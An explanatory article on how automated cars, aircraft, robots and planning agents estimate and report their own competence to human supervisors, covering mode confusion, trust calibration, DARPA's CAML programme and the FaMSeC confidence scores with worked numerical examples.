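# Machines that report their own competence and confidence to human supervisors

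## What a machine's confidence signal is for

Machine self-confidence is an automated system's estimate of how well it will do at a task. Software computes the estimate from the system's models, data and plans, and a designer decides how to present it to the person in charge, such as with a number, a coloured bar, a tone, a vibration in the seat or a sentence. Any such output is a confidence signal, and its purpose is to help the person decide how far to rely on the machine. Some experimental cars display how certain they are of the road ahead, some robots estimate their chances of success before setting out, and AI agents can attach a percentage to an answer. Whether these signals improve people's decisions is an open question, because the signals can be wrong and people have to interpret them.

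### Supervising instead of operating

In supervisory control, a driver, pilot or robot operator acts as a supervisor, who watches an automated system and steps in when it fails instead of controlling it from moment to moment. Aviation is moving toward this arrangement. In *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) give the examples of air taxis, parcel drones and military surveillance aircraft, whose supervisors may never see the aircraft and have to work out from telemetry how it is doing.

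Picture a car with two functions, one that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front and one that keeps it in its lane. The lane markings fade. The steering function switches itself off, the speed function carries on, and a small icon turns from green to grey. The driver misses the icon. She now believes that the car is steering when it is not, and at the next bend she will do nothing until it drifts. This is mode confusion: the supervisor believes the automation is in one state while it is in another, and so expects the wrong behaviour. (Researchers can hunt for such traps formally, by comparing a model of the machine with a model of what its user believes.)

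Now suppose the icon is still green and the driver has seen it. Steering assistance is on, as she thinks, but the bend is too tight for it. She knows which mode the car is in but overestimates what it can do. Both drivers have an expectation gap, a difference between what they expect the automation to do and what it will do. A bigger icon might have helped the driver who missed the change of mode, but it wouldn't help this one. Her case is the main argument for adding a confidence signal to the display.

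### Who has to watch the road

The engineering standards body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important boundary for supervisors is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the human is still driving and "must constantly supervise", according to a chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At Level 3, the system drives under limited conditions, such as in a traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat has to drive only when the system prompts them to.

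A takeover request is an alert that the driver must resume control now. Level 3 automation depends on it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a Level 3 driver in its *Levels of Automation* as someone who need only be available to take over when asked. Level 2 doesn't guarantee a warning, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says in its own *Levels of Automation* that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

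The SAE levels describe the role that a feature's design assigns to people, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so in a car with features at several levels, the driver's duties can change in the middle of a journey. SAE excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver about hazards, because they do not change anyone's role. By the same reasoning, adding a confidence display would not raise a feature from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 driver whose screen shows 95% has to watch the road as closely as one with no screen, although the number could suggest otherwise.

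The hardest case is the silent failure, which the system does not detect and so does not announce. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An alarm that depends on the machine detecting its own fault cannot help in such a case. A confidence signal might help if the estimate falls whenever conditions become unfamiliar, whether or not there is a fault. But it might not help if the navigation computer has a wrong position and nothing to check it against, because the computer would still calculate a high probability of reaching port.

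### What the signal carries

A dashboard could show four things that are easily confused. One is competence, which is how well the system performs a given task under given conditions. Competence can only be judged against a standard, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes that standard in its definition of competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of a system if it is to carry out tasks to some desired level. A delivery robot that arrives within the hour nineteen times in twenty may be competent to deliver groceries but unfit to carry blood for transfusion.

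Machine self-confidence is the system's estimate of its own competence. Uncertainty is narrower and usually concerns a single quantity, such as the probability that a shape in the camera image is a pedestrian. Either can change without the other. If a car is stopping anyway, high uncertainty about whether a shape is a bin or a bollard need not lower the odds of a safe stop. A car may also classify every object in view correctly and still have poor chances on ice. A mode indicator ("steering assist on") conveys neither self-confidence nor uncertainty. It shows which function is running, and it is correct unless it is broken. Self-confidence is a forecast, so it can be wrong even when the system is working as designed.

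What a confidence report is useful for also depends on when it is made. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used an assessment made before the task. A line above the map rated the robot's confidence in reaching its goal from "very bad" to "very good", and the operator could then drive the robot by hand or let it drive itself. Such a forecast helps the operator decide whether to delegate at all, but it can become outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) gives the example of a rescue robot carrying supplies through a disaster area. If falling debris changes its route, the confidence computed at the start no longer describes the job. Recomputing confidence continuously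 can waste processing power, so their method updates it only when the robot's observations differ enough from its predictions. A report made after the task helps the supervisor decide whether to assign the next one and check past estimates against what happened.

### Calibrated machines and calibrated people

The standard check is to group tasks by the confidence the system reported and count the successes in each group. The system is calibrated if about 80 in every 100 tasks it rated at 80% succeeded, and the same holds for tasks it rated at 60% or 95%. A single case can't show whether a system is calibrated, since some tasks rated at 80% should fail. Calibration alone also doesn't make a signal useful. A robot that completes 80 of its 100 missions and reports 80% before every one is calibrated, but its operator can't tell from those reports which missions to keep for herself.

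The supervisor's side of the matter is trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't fully determine it, because a driver may trust a system and still have no time to switch it on. People tend to misuse automation when they trust it beyond what it can do. When they trust it too little, they leave capable equipment idle, like the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review who rejected automated controllers.

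Lee and See divide appropriate trust into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. A driver who expects lane centring to hold in deep snow, where it cannot, is poorly calibrated. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. A driver who trusts the system almost equally on a dry motorway and on a flooded lane has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. The driver might rely on the car's speed control but not its steering (functional specificity), and might trust the steering less for the half minute that low sun blinds the camera (temporal specificity).

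A good manual could improve calibration somewhat by telling readers that the system handles most motorways but few country roads, and a careful reader would adjust. Resolution and temporal specificity need information that changes as the road changes. A live confidence signal provides this, as long as its estimate changes with the system's competence.

Less is known about how people use information to calibrate their trust. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, a paper on automated driving, describes research on the psychological processes involved as rather scarce. Self-reported trust can also be misleading. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not match their reports. Israelsen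 and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence what users do. Higher reported trust among supervisors is therefore weak evidence that a signal works, and if the machine is poor at the task, it is evidence of harm.

### From a warning panel to a research programme

In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues published work on representing an autonomous system's self-confidence through its competency boundaries, the limits beyond which it can no longer do the job. Conlon and colleagues (2022) describe that work as treating self-confidence as the system's belief in its ability to meet mission goals. It modelled this belief across the stages of sensing, optimising and verifying a plan, and acting on it, and displayed the result on a Trust Annunciator Panel, named after the banks of warning lights in a cockpit. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*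 (2022), experts had to assign the panel's values in advance for every scenario the system might meet, which is difficult when the system is meant to handle situations nobody listed. Later work, including the framework that Israelsen and colleagues call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has the system compute the values itself.

In January 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). The programme aimed to build systems that continuously assess their own performance as weather, light and other conditions change, and report the result to their human teammates in an easily understood form. According to the programme page, DARPA's *CAML*, such a system should also hold information about its learned abilities, the conditions under which it learned them,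 its strategies and the situations those strategies suit. Commanders would use this information to choose between machines and to decide how much autonomy to give each one.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported four contracts, worth $20.9 million in total, to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. BAE's software, MindfuL, built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the clearest example of the intended product. Defence Online printed sample statements. One reports better than 99% accuracy over 1,000 runs past obstacles in dry sunshine. Another reports 80% accuracy over only 100 runs in rain and ends with "manual override recommended". That recommendation goes beyond reporting confidence, because it includes a judgment the supervisor would otherwise make from the figures.

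*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes BAE's test on a simulated self-driving car. A neural network judged the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them. A second program then learned which conditions determined how well the network performed, and which of its characteristic internal patterns ("strategies") the network used in each condition.

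The software scored highly on three of DARPA's four measures. Coverage, the ability to identify the conditions that matter, was above 95%. Correctness, the share of trials in which the software predicted the network's strategy, was 90%, or 100% when the software could predict a spread of likely strategies instead of one. Fidelity, how well the estimated performance agreed with the actual performance, was 99% when the software used its full description of the conditions and 80% when the researchers confined it to a high-level summary over a few combinations. That drop deserves more attention than the higher scores, because the summary is the version a busy supervisor could read. The paper defines the fourth measure, reliability, as how often the system meets requirements set by its operator, but gives no score for it. It also reports no test with human users, so the figures show how good the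 estimates are but not how people would use them. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

### Two answers

In DARPA's view, a confidence signal reveals a hidden state of the machine. People judge each other's abilities fairly well from a little observed behaviour, but Israelsen and colleagues argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. The machine should therefore report what the observer cannot infer. In DARPA's announcement, Jiangying Zhou, a programme manager at the agency, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. According to the announcement, the rider can use these facts to make an informed decision.

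If the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions, 900 correct out of 1,000 fits a true accuracy of roughly 88% to 92%, at the 95% level of statistical confidence, and 98 out of 99 fits anything from 94.5% to almost 100%. The car with the shorter record is clearly better at this task, although we can learn little from its record about rare situations. Many riders would presumably take "more than 1,000 times" as the safer sign and get into the worse car, so the two statements could mislead even though both were true.

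The core of the rival answer is that the signal is one more state of the machine that people can misread, just as they misread its modes. The estimate may be wrong, and Israelsen and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to tell whether a given assessment of competence is correct. Or the estimate may be sound but refer to a standard that the supervisor does not share. In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, "good" meant good relative to a score threshold that the researchers had fixed, and an operator who cared mostly about speed could reasonably have taken the word to mean something else. On this view, the supervisor must now understand the machine's self-assessment correctly as well as the machine itself.

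If a machine's confidence signal reveals something useful, supervisors who have it should step in more often where the machine is weak, and less often where it is strong, than supervisors who have only a mode indicator. If the signal is mainly another thing to misread, supervisors will look at it and perhaps like it, but they will intervene no better than before, or worse when the estimate is wrong.

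## Theory: what a confidence signal adds to mode-confusion analysis

If an analyst precisely describes how a machine works and how its supervisor thinks it works, a computer can search for every situation in which the two descriptions disagree. Analysts usually use this kind of search to find mode confusion. Extending it to cover the machine's competence shows which problems a confidence signal can fix and which new ones it creates.

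### Two state machines, run together

A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A lamp with a push switch has two states, on and off, and one event, a push of the switch. Engineers often describe control systems this way. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) treats the operator's mental model, her idea of how the system behaves, as a second state machine. Both machines receive the same events, and a program looks for a sequence after which they no longer match.

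Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture that ends the climb there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, now without an upper limit. The aircraft flew through its assigned altitude, with no sign of danger except that a small window on the panel had gone blank, and levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

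Rushby models the autopilot with two variables: which of four climb modes is on, and whether the capture is armed. In the pilot's model, the only variable is whether the capture is on, and it stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. The two models agree if the pilot believes the capture is on whenever the autopilot is set to stop at that altitude, and only then. A program called Murφ tried the events in every possible order and took 0.24 seconds to find a disagreement, which came from the same steps that surprised the captain: arming the capture, approaching the altitude, then selecting vertical speed.

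Leveson and Palmer had analysed the incident by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added it to the model, the search found a new mismatch, and correcting that exposed a third. One more change removed the last mismatch. A search like this covers every order of events, which no number of simulator sessions could do, but it covers only the model, and Rushby did not claim that the model matched the real autopilot.

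Rushby then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any moment, and a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, the search finds no surprises after any of her actions. The light works because it displays a variable that the autopilot already holds.

Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* instead proposes a formal procedure for generating the interface and the user manual. The procedure determines what information the display must carry, but not its graphic design. *Automated driving aids* (2013) applies formal modelling to cars, including adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

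### A lane-centring system with three states

A lane-centring system might have three states: off, active and competent, or active and not competent, where "competent" means able to hold the lane on the stretch ahead. The driver's model of the system has only two states, off and active. Pressing the button changes the state in both the system and the driver's model, but entering a bend that is too tight for the system changes only the system's state.

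A search for mode confusion finds no problem here, because the driver always knows whether the system is active. The problem appears only if the analyst also checks that the driver expects the car to hold its lane exactly when it can. Pressing the button and then entering the bend is enough to produce an expectation gap.

An indicator could show green when the system is competent and amber when it is not. If the indicator is perfect and the driver looks at it, her mental model has a state for each state of the car, and the disagreement disappears. This is the same fix as Rushby's light, but the car has no variable that records its actual competence, only an estimate that can be wrong in either direction. The indicator may show amber on a bend that the car could take, which is a false alarm. Or it may show green on a bend that the car cannot take, in which case the driver is as mistaken as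 she was without the indicator, and the green light supports her mistake.

The search will always find a route to "green but not competent", because the model has to allow for a wrong estimate. It finds the same route whether this happens on one bend in ten or one in ten million. State machines of this kind don't include how often events happen, so an analyst can use them to show that the gap remains, but not to judge whether the indicator is worth having.

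Rushby suggests measuring the load on an operator by the number of states in the simplest mental model that keeps track of the system. By this measure, the confidence indicator adds to the driver's load by raising the number of states from two to three, and a percentage would raise it much further. *Finding Safety Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, a poster on adaptive cruise control, says that some of a car's internal states should stay hidden so that the display does not tell the driver too much. By that reasoning, the dashboard should show a change in confidence only if the driver should act differently because of it.

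### What an imperfect indicator is worth

Suppose the system fails ten times, and a driver without an indicator catches seven of the failures and misses three. An indicator turns amber before some of the failures and stays green for the rest. With the indicator, she will probably catch more of the flagged failures, but she may catch fewer of the others because she watches the road less when the light is green.

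| Failures flagged, out of 10 | Caught when flagged | Caught when not flagged | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | – | 70% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 95% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 95% | 0% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 85% | 0% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 95% | 20% | 3.5 |

In the second row she misses 0.4 of the 8 flagged failures and 1.6 of the other 2. She catches one more failure in ten than she would without the indicator, but most of the failures she still misses now happen under a green light. If she stops watching under green altogether, she still misses fewer failures than with no indicator if she responds to amber 95% of the time, but more if she responds only 85% of the time.

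The driver in the last row behaves exactly like the one in the second row, but her indicator flags 6 failures instead of 8, and she misses more failures than she would without it. With these catch rates, the indicator has to flag more than two-thirds of failures to help.

In general, let *f* be the share of failures that the indicator flags, *a* the driver's catch rate when it flags them, *g* her catch rate when it does not, and *c* her catch rate without an indicator. The indicator reduces missed failures if

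*f* × (*a* − *c*) > (1 − *f*) × (*c* − *g*).

The left side is what she gains under amber, and the right side is what she loses under green. On the right side, the lapse in her watching is multiplied by the share of failures that the indicator misses, so a lapse that does little harm with a good indicator can do severe harm with a mediocre one.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split human error in the same way for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. In their illustrative figures, readers miss 18% of easy cancers without a prompt and 14% when the software marks them. For difficult cancers, the rates are 90% and 40%. Although nine-tenths of the cancers are easy, reducing the software's misses on them tenfold lowers the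 overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Better software cannot bring the overall rate below the share of cancers that readers miss even when the prompts are correct.

The light's usefulness to the driver therefore depends on which failures turn it amber. Suppose that without it she would always miss the same three failures out of 10, perhaps those on gentle bends with misleading old road markings. An indicator that flags eight of the 10 might flag all three, or it might flag only one, along with the seven she would have caught anyway. In the second case it can help her catch at most one more failure. Developers who test an estimator without a driver would score the two indicators equally.

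Both calculations ignore false alarms. Strigini and colleagues model only missed cancers, and the table has no column for amber signals on bends that the car could take. When failures are rare, most amber signals may be false even if the indicator is good, and this could weaken the driver's response to all of them.

### What a useful signal needs

The inequality can hold only if the signal varies with failure, the driver notices it in time, and the signal implies an action she can perform better than the machine.

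A signal can have a high detection rate without being related to failure. An indicator that turned amber at random on 80% of all stretches would also flag about 80% of failures. It would give the driver no reason to watch one stretch more closely than another, and if she paid less attention under green, she would do so on stretches where failure was just as likely.

Noticing the light is harder for a driver than for Rushby's pilot, who checks it before each action. While the car steers itself, the driver may do nothing for minutes, so no action prompts her to look, and the failure comes when she needs to act. She could miss a small light even if it were perfectly accurate, which is an argument for a sound or a vibration, or for turning the light amber well before the bend.

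Taking over helps only if the driver is more likely than the car to handle the situation well. In thick fog the car's confidence may fall because its camera cannot see, but the driver cannot see either. A confidence signal gives her an estimate of the car's chances, but she has to judge her own.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that combining the two is difficult even when the machine's figures are perfectly calibrated. They study a person who makes a yes-or-no decision with a classifier's help, and they assume that a rational person trusts a prediction more when the stated confidence is higher. They show that in some situations no decision rule with this property gives the best results.

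A robot operator could face the same problem. Suppose she can drive the robot by hand, which succeeds 65% of the time, or let it drive itself. Before each of 200 runs, the robot displays its confidence as either 80% or 60%, and she feels either at ease or uneasy about the terrain. These numbers are also invented.

| Robot displays | Operator at ease | Operator uneasy | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
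| 80% | 60 of 60 succeed | 20 of 40 succeed | 80 of 100 |
| 60% | 18 of 40 succeed | 42 of 60 succeed | 60 of 100 |

The robot is calibrated, and the operator's feelings are informative too. The robot succeeds on 78% of runs when she is at ease and 62% when she is uneasy. But when she is uneasy, the robot does better when it displays 60% than when it displays 80%. Perhaps she has spotted loose gravel that looks like open ground to the robot's sensors. If she lets the robot drive whenever it displays 80% and drives by hand otherwise, 145 runs succeed. If she also takes over whenever she is uneasy, 151 succeed, the most possible under any rule that treats higher confidence as a reason for more trust. The best possible rule gets 154, but few people would find it and fewer would follow it, because an uneasy operator would have to trust the robot only when it displays the lower number.

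Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the machine separately for each level of the person's own confidence. On the uneasy runs, the robot would display 50% instead of 80% and 70% instead of 60%, and the operator could simply trust the higher number. Data from four tasks in which people had a classifier's help suggest that confidence aligned in this way leads to better decisions, although this evidence comes from comparing different tasks. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also help people learn the best policy more efficiently. However, the machine needs to know how confident the person is before it displays anything, which is possible when a doctor can type in a first opinion but not when a driver is approaching a bend.

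*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result by a similar argument. If a fixed rule for combining the forecasts of two calibrated agents is guaranteed never to do worse than the weaker of the two, it amounts to always deferring to the same agent. This is because an agent's forecasts are generally no longer calibrated once the other agent's forecast is known, as with the operator's uneasy runs. The one exception is a rule in which one agent steps in only when it is certain, and so catches the other's obvious errors.

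For a car, this would mean showing amber only for bends that the system is sure it cannot take. But such an indicator would flag fewer failures, and the table shows what happens if the driver still relaxes under green. A designer who wants every amber to be right must also keep drivers from assuming that green guarantees the system can take the bend.

### How people read the signal

Every result above depends on an assumed model of the supervisor. Rushby says the method covers only a small fragment of human thinking and does not cover people who cannot recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider people much harder to model than machines or their surroundings. They list trust and vigilance, which would determine the catch rate under green, among the hidden states that are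 difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

The lack of timing is an easier gap to close. Rushby's state machines put events in order but do not represent the time between them, so they cannot show whether an amber light leaves enough time to respond. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combine model checking with a simulation of pilot and automation that includes time.

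The meaning of the signal is harder to deal with. One driver may take green to mean that the road ahead is easy, another that the steering is working, and a third that she may look at her phone. An analyst can write each reading as a separate state machine and find where it goes wrong. Rushby similarly proposes checking a mental model of the Airbus A320 against the behaviour of the A340, and training pilots who change aircraft on the differences. The same check would suit a driver who rents a car in which green means something else. But a manufacturer cannot learn from it how many drivers hold each reading, or whether drivers change their reading after a month of green lights.

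In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use the term "apparent" over-reliance for cases where operators fail to react because the computer gave no alarm. The word "apparent" matters for the driver who sees a green light. If the light is nearly always right, easing off may be a sensible use of her limited attention, even though it leaves her unprepared for the failures it doesn't signal. Neither the search nor the inequality predicts how far she will ease off, so researchers have to measure that by watching people use the indicator.

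## Simulation tests of planning agents that score their own chances

How many failures an indicator flags depends on how the machine computes its confidence. A planning agent already has a model of the world, so it can use that model to simulate its plan many times and count how often each outcome occurs. Israelsen and colleagues developed a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which includes a set of scores based on this idea. Researchers have tested the scores mainly in simulation, where they can repeat a task thousands of times and change one condition at a time. The drawback is that they also write the rules of the world the agent has to predict.

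### A delivery truck as a decision problem

In the framework's running example, a self-driving truck carries doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal the cargo. At each junction the truck's software chooses to go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. A human dispatcher's only control is to approve or cancel the delivery before it starts.

Engineers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are all the combinations of truck and gang positions, and the actions are the truck's choices. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward model assigns −100 for every step on the road, −1,000 for being caught and +1,000 for reaching the destination.

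A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A solver is a program that looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving less weight to rewards further in the future. On a small road network, a solver called value iteration finds the best policy exactly. On a large one, engineers use approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures a limited number of steps ahead.

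Chance affects both the truck and the gang, so the same policy can end well or badly. In one example, Israelsen and colleagues simulated the best policy 10,000 times, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through. A dispatcher might want to cancel such a trip even though no other policy would do better.

### Five factors

FaMSeC scores five parts of the decision process separately.

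| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | An extra stop or a tighter deadline |
| Solver quality | Is the plan good enough for the task? | Fewer samples for the search |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | A coarser model of how things move |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software understand what the user wants? | Unclear instructions from the dispatcher |
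| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | A first delivery, or earlier failures on the same roads |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have detailed implementations. The other three are harder because they concern choices people made when they set up the problem. For user intent, Israelsen and colleagues separate correctness (whether the rewards rank results as the user would) from coverage (whether the model includes everything that matters). They know of no technique that measures coverage. If a dispatcher cares about squashed doughnuts but the model has no variable for them, no score computed from that model will reflect her concern.

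Past experience could include the records of other trucks. Suppose fuel becomes expensive and the gang waits in ambush instead of chasing trucks. Another company's truck may encounter this first, and its record could then lower the confidence of trucks whose models are still based on a chase.

### From simulated runs to a word

Outcome assessment starts with a threshold *t*, the lowest total reward that the evaluator would accept. With the truck's rewards, a threshold of 0 means reaching the destination within ten steps without being caught. The software simulates the policy many times and records the total reward *z* of each run. It then computes two averages over all the runs:

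*G* = average of max(*z* − *t*, 0)

*L* = average of max(*t* − *z*, 0)

*G* measures how far the runs exceed the threshold, and *L* how far they fall short. They are known in finance as the upper and lower partial moments, and analysts use their ratio to judge investments. The ratio *G*/*L* can be anything from zero to infinity, so FaMSeC squashes it with a logistic function, which in its simplest setting reduces to

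score = 2 / (1 + e^(−log(*G*/*L*))) − 1 = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

The score is −1 if every run falls short, 0 if gains and shortfalls balance, and 1 if every run exceeds the threshold.

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs return +60 and 20 return −100. With a threshold of 0, *G* is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and *L* is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the score is 28/68, or 0.41. This is "good" on the verbal scale that Conlon and colleagues used in their 2022 experiment. Scores from −0.25 to 0.25 are "fair", scores above that up to 0.75 are "good", and higher scores are "very good". "Bad" and "very bad" cover the corresponding negative ranges.

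| Threshold | *G* | *L* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20 | 0.41 | good |
| 20 | 32 | 24 | 0.14 | fair |
| 50 | 8 | 30 | −0.58 | bad |

The robot and the simulated runs are the same in all three rows, and only the evaluator's demands differ.

The formula here is the one in the FaMSeC paper. The 2022 paper prints a different pair of equations, presumably a misprint. With the threshold of 0 used in that experiment, those equations cannot give a score below zero, so they would never produce the labels "bad" and "very bad".

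If an agent reported only its expected reward, which its solver already maximises, supervisors could not see the risk. The 100 runs described above have an average reward of +28, as would 100 runs that each returned exactly +28. FaMSeC gives the robot with steady returns a score of 1 and the risky one 0.41. Engineers also set rewards arbitrarily and adjust them until the robot behaves well, so an average of 28 means little to anyone else.

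The score isn't a probability, so robots with different success rates can get the same score. The robot in the example scored 0.41 with an 80% success rate, but a robot that gained or lost equal amounts would score 0.41 if it succeeded about 71% of the time. If every run exceeds the threshold, the score is 1, however small or large the margin. A small number of simulations can also miss a rare disaster. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 per task in 2022. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening in each run, 100 simulations will contain no accident about 37% of the time, and the robot will then report a score of 1 if every run clears the threshold.

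Some versions count only how often runs succeed and ignore the margins. In the example, the ratio is then 80 to 20 and the score is 0.6. This score can be converted back into a success rate, so it is easier to check against actual outcomes.

Generalized outcome assessment, a later extension, ranks the possible results from worst to best instead of using rewards. Suppose the ranks are caught (1), late (2) and on time (3), with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The method weights each acceptable result by one plus its distance above the threshold, which is the lowest acceptable rank, and each unacceptable result by its distance below the threshold. If late deliveries are acceptable, the upper sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3, the lower sum is 0.2 and the score is (1.3 − 0.2) / (1.3 + 0.2) = 0.73. If only on-time deliveries are acceptable, the sums are 0.5 and 0.7, and the score drops to −0.17.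 A dispatcher can probably state a threshold more easily as a rank than in units of reward.

### Rating the planner

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the planner did a poor job. Israelsen and colleagues showed this on a road network with several escape routes, where the best policy earns a high score. When they used a policy from a solver that had stopped too early, every simulated run ended below zero and the score fell to −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score would have wrongly attributed it to the road network.

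Solver quality separates the two explanations by comparing the truck's planner with a trusted planner that runs for longer and uses more computing power than the truck can carry. The trusted planner is too slow to run before each delivery, so the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained two neural networks to predict the average and spread of its rewards on a new task. Before setting out, the truck simulates its own planner and compares the resulting rewards with that prediction.

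The comparison combines two quantities. The Hellinger distance *H* measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The scale factor *f* is the gap between the two average rewards, divided by the full range of rewards seen in training. Without *f*, the method would treat average rewards of 1 and 2 as completely different if each had almost no spread, even on tasks where rewards run from −1,000 to 1,000. The result is

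*M* = ±√*f* × *H*,

with a plus sign if the truck's planner earns more on average and a minus sign if it earns less. (The paper's printed equation has the signs the other way round, which contradicts its own text and results.) Another logistic function turns *M* into a score from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the two planners are equally good.

On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead matched a trusted planner that looked 9 steps ahead, while those that looked only 1 to 3 steps ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. A planner that worked well on the small network would have failed on the larger one, and its score would have shown this before it set out.

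Looking further ahead did not always help. In the larger town, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the longer-range planners could predict enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which lowered its reward.

These two comparisons simulated both planners directly. The tests that relied on the neural networks' predictions used only the 13-junction network, so they give little evidence of how well the shortcut works on larger ones.

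### Reassessing during the task

Both scores describe the situation before departure. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues proposed an event-triggered method for updating confidence on the way. The robot simulates the whole task in advance and stores what it expects to observe at each step. As it travels, it compares each observation with the stored forecast using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. A value near zero means the observation was very unexpected. If the index falls below a limit, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from its current position and reports a new confidence.

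Suppose the robot predicts a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of seeing one, 8% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If it sees one, the less likely results add up to 10%, which is above the researchers' limit of 5%, so it carries on. If it sees two, the only less likely result has a 2% chance, so it reassesses. With these numbers, the robot would reassess at one step in ten even if its forecast were perfect. These false alarms waste some computing time but do little other harm, because the new simulation will give roughly the same confidence as the old one.

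Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of 50 by 50 squares, where a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. Craters damaged it, and dust made its movements less predictable. One version of the robot picked a destination at random, another picked the one with the highest confidence at the start, and the third could reassess and change its destination on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries on a map that stayed the same and 100 on a map that changed at step 10 without the robot's knowledge.

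On the unchanged map, both versions that used confidence made significantly more deliveries than the random one, and reassessment made no difference. On the changing map, the version that reassessed beat the other two. The experiment had no version that reassessed at fixed intervals, so it shows that updating helps but not how much computing the surprise trigger saves.

A second test added obstacles partway through an easy task and removed them later, or did the reverse in a hard task. Average confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor would need confidence to respond to difficulty in this way, but it can do so and still be too high throughout. The test did not compare reported confidence with how often the robot succeeded.

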